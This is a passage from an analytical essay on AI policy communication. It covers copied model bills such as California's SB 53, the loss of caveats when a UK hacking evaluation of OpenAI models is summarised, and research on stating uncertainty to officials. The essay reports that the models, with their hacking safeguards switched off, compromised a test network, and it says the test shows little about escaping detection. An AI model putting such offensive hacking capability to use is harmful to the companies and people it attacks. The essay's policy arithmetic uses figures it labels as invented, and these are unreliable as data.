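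SB 53 follows this advice only partly. Its second test is the company's revenue, and Bommasani and colleagues warned that generic company measures like this could miss small but important developers such as China's DeepSeek. But they also wrote that a revenue threshold might suit a law that aims to protect startups, so both supporters and opponents of the test could quote them. In the law's findings, legislators acknowledged that models from smaller companies may pose catastrophic risks in future and require another law.

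The EU's duties for models above its compute threshold have applied since August 2025, and SB 53 took effect in January 2026. California's Department of Technology must send the legislature its first recommendations on SB 53's definitions by 1 January 2027. The June 2026 federal order relies on tests of hacking ability instead of compute. Congress could make the California review irrelevant by passing a law that overrides SB 53.

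### Model bills

A model bill is a complete text that an outside group writes for legislators in any state to introduce. For *Copy, Paste, Legislate*, a 2019 investigation, reporters from USA Today, the Arizona Republic and the Center for Public Integrity used software to compare nearly a million state bills with known models. They found that over eight years, legislators had introduced more than 10,000 bills copied almost entirely from model bills, and more than 2,100 of those had become law.

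Some of the bills had titles that hid their purpose. The Asbestos Transparency Act sounds as if it helps people with asbestos-related illnesses, but companies wrote it, and it made compensation harder to claim. A legislator who read only the title and a favorable summary could have sponsored it in good faith.

Matching text is good evidence of where wording came from, but it doesn't show that the model bill's author changed anyone's mind. Some sponsors had probably wanted such a law for years and used the model bill to save work. The software also misses carefully rewritten bills. Alexander Hertel-Fernandez's *Who Passes Business's "Model Bills"?* (2014) used leaked documents from the American Legislative Exchange Council, a business-backed group that writes many model bills, and found that legislators relied on the group's bills more when they lacked the staff and time to develop policy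 themselves. Many state legislators working on AI also lack that staff and time.

Nobody seems to have published a comparable study of recent AI bills. The closest is by Chinnu Parinandi and colleagues, who analysed 181 state bills on AI from 2018 to 2022. Parinandi told Grossmann (2025) in *Making AI policy* that they had found no statistically significant sign of states following one another, and that states weren't yet passing copycat laws. Consumer groups seemed to be behind the laws that protected the public, while large technology companies drove those meant to attract investment. But the researchers studied which states adopted laws and didn't check for shared wording, and their data end around the release of ChatGPT.

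Copying has probably increased since then. MultiState (2025) tracked 1,102 state AI bills in 2025 and counted 33 broad consumer protection bills similar to Colorado's 2024 law, but only about a dozen on AI safety. Colorado postponed its law that August, before it took effect, so the other states were considering untested rules. In December 2025 New York's governor signed a law on frontier models after legislators agreed to bring it closer to California's SB 53. Similar laws make compliance easier for companies that operate in both states, but any mistake in California's definitions may now affect New York too.

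### What gets copied with the wording

Careless copying is sometimes easy to spot. In 2011, a Florida legislator introduced a resolution that still contained the American Legislative Exchange Council's mission statement, then withdrew it and filed a corrected version.

Technical mistakes are harder for a legislator to notice. The Assembly committee's September 2025 analysis gave SB 1047's threshold as 10^26 operations per second, when the actual threshold is 10^26 operations in total. SB 53 itself gets this right. If SB 53 had repeated the mistake, it would have covered nobody, because running at that speed would take tens of billions of current AI chips.

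Official summaries can also describe provisions that are no longer in the bill. The Senate's last analysis of SB 53, dated the day before the final vote, cites a trade group's letter attacking a $100 million computing-cost threshold that was already absent from the July version. It also cites a letter from supporters praising the Attorney General's power to update the definition, a power the September amendments had removed. A senator who relied on either letter would have been wrong about what the bill did.

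Copied text can also spread a private group's interests, though that doesn't necessarily make the text wrong. The American Bail Coalition had a commercial reason to help draft Idaho's law on pretrial risk software, but the transparency it requires may still be worth having. Another state that copied the law would adopt the coalition's choices about what to regulate and what to leave alone, probably without knowing who made them.

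Analysts who propose a clause usually explain its purpose and limits in a separate document, which people can easily leave behind when they copy the clause. The Biden order's number was meant to be temporary, but nothing in the phrase that California reused indicates this. Limits are more likely to survive if they are written into the clause itself, for example as an expiry date or a duty to review the number. SB 53 includes a duty to review, though the legislature is free to ignore the resulting recommendations.

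## Accuracy against reach

On 1 December 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute published the results of its hardest hacking test so far. By the next evening, news sites had covered the test in several languages and a minister had discussed it on television. Hardly anything in the coverage was false, but the headlines alone would have given readers a very different idea of what happened than the report would.

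### One test at three lengths

The test network, called Zero Energy, imitates the computer systems of a company that does sensitive research. The institute had left a weak route into an earlier test network for models to find. It planted none this time, according to the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) gives the number of attempts and the caveats. In about 100 words, a fair summary might be:

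Three OpenAI models attacked a simulated company network with no planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra compromised it in all 12 attempts and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 it completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The testers had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking. The network had automated defences, but no security team was watching it. A setup error also gave the models more internal access than intended, so they started roughly where an attacker already inside the network would. The test therefore shows little about whether they could break in from outside or escape detection.

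A staffer might cut this to about 35 words for a memo:

> Two new OpenAI models, with their safeguards switched off, compromised the AI Security Institute's hardest test network in every completed attempt, while an older model always failed. No security team was watching the network.

And a headline might be:

> AI models beat UK's hardest hacking test

The memo omits the setup error, and the headline omits all three caveats. The published versions leave out the caveats in much the same way. The table compares the abstract of the full paper, the AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), with Thesis9's article and three other news items: Geo News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), an AFP story; Euronews' *OpenAI models crack UK's toughest hacking test in five hours* (2026); and Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the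 UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

| Version | Safeguards off | No security team | Setup error | "A floor, not a ceiling" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute, abstract | Yes | No | No | No |
| Constantin, headline and summary line | Yes | No | No | No |
| Euronews, headline and summary line | No | No | No | Yes |
| Geo News, whole story | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Thesis9, opening paragraph | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

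The setup error probably disappears first because it takes the longest to explain. But it matters most for the claim that the models "broke into" a network, since they started partly inside it. Thesis9 fits all three caveats into one 30-word sentence, so lack of space isn't always the reason for leaving them out.

The last column shows a different problem. The institute called its results "a floor, not a ceiling", meaning that the models can probably do more than the test showed. The floor applies to their ability under the test's conditions, but a reader who sees the phrase without the caveats could easily take it as the minimum danger to a real company with a security team.

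Short versions also tend to use the most extreme number. The "five hours" in two of the headlines was GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run, which cost about $50, while its median cost was $168. AFP put the five hours next to the five months the institute spent building the network. Thesis9 points out that this compares the time taken to pass a test with the time taken to write one.

Someone who wanted to dismiss the result could write an equally accurate headline, such as "AI passed hacking test with safeguards off, nobody watching and a head start". That headline leaves out that two models succeeded in all 23 completed attempts on a network that experts had tried to make secure.

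The comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol is one finding that stays quite accurate in a short summary. That model, which OpenAI released in July, apparently faced the same conditions and failed every time, though the institute says it might have done better with more time or different prompting. The caveats affect this comparison much less than they affect any claim about real companies. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Sky News that nobody had expected a model to solve the test until next year. His remark is about the pace of progress, so it is fair even without the caveats.

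### A rough calculation

Suppose, for illustration, that a memo reaches 5% of its intended audience and 10% of its readers misunderstand it. A headline about the same finding reaches 60%, but half of them misunderstand it. Count each correct understanding as a gain of 1 and each wrong one as a loss of c. If a message reaches a share r of the audience and a share m of those people misread it, its value per member of the audience is:

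V = r × [(1 − m) − c × m]

For the memo, this is 0.05 × (0.9 − 0.1c), or 0.045 − 0.005c. For the headline, it is 0.6 × (0.5 − 0.5c), or 0.30 − 0.30c. The two are equal when 0.255 = 0.295c, so the headline is better only if c is below about 0.86. If a wrong understanding does as much harm as a right one does good (c = 1), the headline's good and harm cancel out, while the memo still does a little good.

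c depends on what people do as a result of their mistake. It is close to zero if an official misreads a headline and then asks for a briefing, but it could be well above one if the official votes for a law aimed at the wrong risk.

A slightly longer headline may be better than either the short one or the memo. Suppose an extra clause cuts the headline's reach from 60% to 40% but also cuts misreading from 50% to 30%. The longer headline is better than the short one whenever c is above about 0.11, and better than the memo until c reaches about 2. These numbers are invented, and nobody seems to have measured how often legislators misread headlines about AI. But the example suggests that giving up some reach to add a clause is often worthwhile.

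The calculation covers a single message, but most analysts need the same offices to listen again. Suppose that c is 0.5 and that opponents keep pointing out what the headlines omit, so that each headline reaches half as many people as the last. The first headline is worth 0.15 and the first memo 0.0425. But the total value of the headlines can never exceed 0.30, and memos that keep their 5% audience overtake that total by the eighth message. The SCOPE email trial sent some offices far more than eight messages.

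Opponents can also make a headline less harmful by rebutting it, because someone who hears both the claim and the rebuttal may end up better informed than someone who hears only one. When policymakers will be contacted repeatedly, starting with something short, as ControlAI does in its briefings, can make them more willing to hear the longer version.

The calculation also counts everyone in the audience equally. If the memo's 5% includes the committee staffer writing the bill, reach is a poor measure of the memo's value.

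### Whether admitting doubt costs trust

Giving a numerical range seems mostly not to reduce readers' trust, though analysts often leave out uncertainty because they fear it will. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports four online experiments with 4,249 members of the public and a fifth experiment with 1,531 readers of the BBC News website. In one experiment, people read that an estimated 1,484,000 people in the UK were unemployed. Some also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, while others were told only that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower".

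Across the four online experiments, giving a range lowered trust in the number slightly, by about 0.15 standard deviations, and hardly affected trust in the source. The vague wording lowered trust in the number by 0.55 and in the source by 0.21. On the BBC website, a range around the unemployment rate had no significant effect on trust in either. People's views on immigration affected how much they trusted migration figures, but not how they reacted to the uncertainty.

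Readers who saw the word "estimated" did not consider the number any less certain. Halving or doubling the width of the range also made little difference. People seem to notice a range without judging its width, so a writer who wants them to know that a range is unusually wide probably has to say so.

Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, found much the same in a study of 10,519 people using COVID-19 figures. Giving a range slightly lowered trust in the number but did not affect trust in the source.

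Presenting an estimate with false confidence can lose more trust later than admitting the uncertainty. Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues (2022), in *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic*, asked 328 British adults to imagine a government announcement about a vaccine. One group was told that the vaccine was 60% effective. The other was told that it was 50 to 70% effective and that the data didn't allow a more precise estimate. Both groups trusted the speaker equally at first. They then read that the best research put the figure nearer 40%. Trust fell in both groups, but it fell further in the group given the single figure, by about a third of a standard deviation.

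The cautious speaker lost less trust even though the 40% figure was outside that speaker's range too. The range may not fully explain this, because the confident announcement also promised an end to restrictions, while the cautious one said only that they might end.

This matters for AI because new evidence so often contradicts old figures. An analyst who gave 2027 as a firm date because of the title of *AI 2027* would already have had to correct it. But these experiments all tested the public, mostly with statistics about the present. Someone who accepts a range around the unemployment rate may react differently to an advocate who says that experts disagree about whether AI could cause a catastrophe.

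### How officials read probabilities

Officials can misread a probability even when the writer thinks it is clear. In 1951 American intelligence analysts wrote that a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". A State Department official asked Sherman Kent, who led the work, what that meant. Kent meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, but the official had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the colleagues who had agreed on the wording what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

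The best experiment on officials took place at the 2015 climate conference in Paris and is reported in Bosetti, Weber and colleagues' *COP21 Climate Negotiators' Responses to Climate Model Forecasts*. The researchers asked 217 policymakers, more than half of them active negotiators, how likely various amounts of warming were by 2100. The policymakers then saw climate models' forecasts for a particular path of emissions and gave new estimates for that path.

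About 19% adopted the forecasts almost exactly and 61% moved towards them, but on average their answers stayed closer to their earlier beliefs. Active negotiators moved less than the other policymakers, perhaps because they were used to defending their country's position. Only 18% of respondents gave initial probabilities that added up to 100%, although the four ranges covered every possible outcome.

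The format of the forecasts affected how policymakers responded. Some saw a box containing 90% of the models' forecasts, with a line for the average. Others saw the same box with a dot for every model, and they moved closer to the evidence than the first group did in every temperature range except the highest. The researchers also tested 140 business students, who followed the forecasts more closely than the policymakers did but didn't respond to the format. The results on trust may therefore not carry over from the public to officials either.

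Other studies of officials suggest that overconfidence is common. *How do policymakers update their beliefs?* (Vivalt and Coville, 2023), based on work with the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank, found that policymakers expected better results from development programmes than researchers did and were more certain of their expectations, though they said they knew the programmes less well. *Biased Policy Professionals* found that staff at the World Bank and Britain's aid ministry interpreted evidence in line with their ideology. Discussion with colleagues may reduce some biases, which is one argument for a meeting over a memo.

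Hjort and colleagues found that Brazilian mayors did at least value large studies more than small ones, but didn't distinguish between studies from rich and poor countries. The mayors evidently paid more attention to how precise a result was than to whether it applied to them. Similarly, an official who hears about 23 successes in 23 attempts may be impressed by the count without asking whether the test network resembles a real one.

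People can trust an analysis without being influenced by it, and uncertainty may lead them to delay. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, a 2019 review, describes an experiment in which students who didn't know whether they had passed an exam were much less likely to book a holiday, and would even pay to postpone the decision. The review identified no systematic research on how stating uncertainty about facts affects decisions. In a 2017 study by Jeffrey Friedman, Jennifer Lerner and Richard Zeckhauser, national security professionals who saw probabilities as numbers instead of words were less willing to support risky actions and more willing to gather additional information. For AI, that could mean delaying either a new model's release or the law that would regulate it, depending on which the official considers risky.

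### How far analysts should try to persuade

In *The Honest Broker* (2007), the political scientist Roger Pielke distinguishes four roles for experts. Pure scientists publish their findings and leave others to use them. Science arbiters answer officials' factual questions. Issue advocates argue for a particular policy. Honest brokers set out a wide range of options so officials can choose according to their own values. Pielke accepts open advocacy as a normal part of democracy but objects to "stealth" advocates, who present a political preference as if the science required it.

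By this standard, the International AI Safety Report is an arbiter, because it assesses evidence but doesn't set out options for officials. Pielke thinks that honest brokering usually takes an institution with varied members, and gives the Office of Technology Assessment as an example. Congress therefore lost one of the bodies best suited to this role when it abolished the office. A wide range of options also takes longer to read, so someone with one hour a week for AI may prefer one proposal from a trusted advocate to eight options from a broker.

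The economist Charles Manski warns against "incredible certitude", his term for precise conclusions that the evidence can't support. His main example is the Congressional Budget Office, which gives Congress a single figure for what a bill will cost or save. In 2010 it estimated that a very complicated health reform would reduce deficits by $138 billion over ten years, and gave no range. Manski repeats a story, probably invented, in which an economist offers President Lyndon Johnson a range and Johnson demands a single number instead.

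If nobody knows which of several policies works best, Manski suggests that governments try more than one and shift towards whichever does better, rather than wait until they know more. American states could do this with AI, unless they all copy the same bill. The approach is much less useful against a disaster that a country can't recover from.

Paul Cairney, Kathryn Oliver and Adam Wellstead (2016) think that scientists worry too much about uncertainty and too little about ambiguity. More evidence can reduce uncertainty, which is a lack of knowledge, but it doesn't settle ambiguity, which arises when people can understand the same problem in several ways. For example, the Zero Energy result could be a reason to restrict powerful models, to give them to defenders quickly, or to spend more on ordinary security, and another 100 runs wouldn't show which to choose. Cairney and colleagues therefore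 advise researchers to learn how policymakers see a problem and to use framing and stories as well as evidence.

This advice is compatible with Manski's, because an analyst can frame the result as a problem of defence and still mention the setup error. It is harder to reconcile with Pielke's, because a successful frame narrows the options that an honest broker tries to widen.

Some advocates think the bigger problem is that hardly anyone delivers the message. Mass_Driver, who estimated that there were three researchers for every advocate, argues that this ratio is backwards. On this view, the main problem is that AI developers have bad incentives, and publishing another paper doesn't change them. García Martínez puts less weight on the ratio but agrees that advocacy urgently needs more money and people. Mass_Driver also counts 299 federal lobbyists who worked for Meta, OpenAI, Alphabet or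 Amazon in 2024. (These companies also lobby on tax, competition and much else, so the number working on AI was presumably smaller.)

The opposite worry is that advocates ask for policies before anyone knows whether they would work. In 2020 Luke Muehlhauser, who oversaw AI governance grants at Open Philanthropy, wrote that it was hard to identify intermediate goals that would clearly make a good outcome more likely. Tighter rules in America and Europe, for example, might reduce the risk of catastrophe or shift development to countries with lower standards. More is known now, though Reuel and colleagues' doubts about watermarking suggest that the problem remains.

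The British "kill switch" amendment suggests that each side is right at a different stage. Without ControlAI's briefings, MPs would probably never have proposed it. But a good study of the government's objection about models hosted abroad might have helped more than another 20 signatures. García Martínez says briefings often raised hard policy questions that took months to think through. Researchers could take more of their questions from these briefings.

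### How much evidence a rule needs

Caveats can reduce an analyst's influence without reducing trust in the analyst, because opponents may quote them as a reason to do nothing. An American tobacco company wrote in a 1969 memo, "Doubt is our product." Tobacco and fossil fuel companies demanded more evidence to delay regulation, and *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), by Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, argues that calls for "evidence-based" AI rules can work in a similar way. The evidence on AI is incomplete in ways that favour inaction. Companies hold much of the relevant information and choose what to release, and researchers find it easier to study harms that have already happened than unprecedented ones.

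Casper and colleagues conclude that governments seeking evidence-based policy should first make rules that produce evidence. They list 15 goals for such rules, including registering models, reporting incidents, protecting whistleblowers and having outsiders assess risks.

That July, a large group of researchers led by Rishi Bommasani defended the evidence-based approach in *Advancing Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, an article in the journal *Science*. They want lawmakers to base rules on credible evidence and also to adopt policies that help produce it. Their proposals include encouraging tests before release, requiring companies to disclose more about safety, monitoring harms after release and protecting independent researchers.

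In practice, the two proposals overlap a lot. They differ mainly on what governments should do about a serious risk while the evidence is incomplete. A high standard of proof makes sense for a harm that a country could notice and repair, but less sense for one that might be irreversible. Someone still has to show that an irreversible harm is plausible enough to justify the burden of a rule, and researchers disagree about that too.

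Both papers give analysts a reason to defend the duller parts of a bill. For example, California dropped from SB 53 a requirement that companies report every theft of a model's weights. Reporting would have cost companies little, and the state would have learned how often thefts happen, which legislators would need to know before deciding whether to require better security.

### Keeping the caveats attached

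Publishing a document in layers helps only if someone has chosen what goes in the top layer. The institute published a long paper, a blog post and an abstract about Zero Energy, but the abstract mentioned only one of the three main caveats. METR publishes a list of misreadings alongside its time-horizon chart, but people can copy the numbers without the list. A chatbot that summarises a report may drop a caveat even if the first page includes it.

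García Martínez advises people negotiating a policy to decide in advance which parts are essential and which are minor. An analyst could treat caveats the same way, by asking which one would change the reader's decision and putting it in the main sentence. For a minister worried about real companies, that sentence might be "Starting with some inside access, the models took over an unwatched test network every time." This still leaves out the safeguards, which matter more to someone deciding whether the public version is safe.

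Stating confidence is harder for AI than for unemployment. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) studied safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough to release. They worked through a fragment of one with seven parts, all of which had to be true. To be 95% confident in the conclusion, a developer would need to be about 99.3% confident in each part, since 0.993 to the seventh power is about 0.95. The researchers doubt that developers could often be that confident, particularly about future events.

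Barrett and colleagues recommend showing confidence visually to executives, meaning the company managers who decide on a release. The Paris experiment gives some support for doing the same with government officials. An analyst could plot each expert's estimate of an AI risk as a dot instead of giving only the average, which would also make it harder to mistake one person's guess for a consensus. But the European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* says there is too little research on how to convey uncertainty to non-scientists, and few of the existing studies tested legislators.

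The last practice is to give every audience the same message. García Martínez advises presenters never to change it to please a party, because politicians compare notes and will notice. Presenters can still choose different examples. They might describe Zero Energy to one MP as a threat to hospitals and to another as a threat to local firms, provided that both hear about the missing security team. They can check that the message is consistent by imagining the two MPs discussing what they heard.
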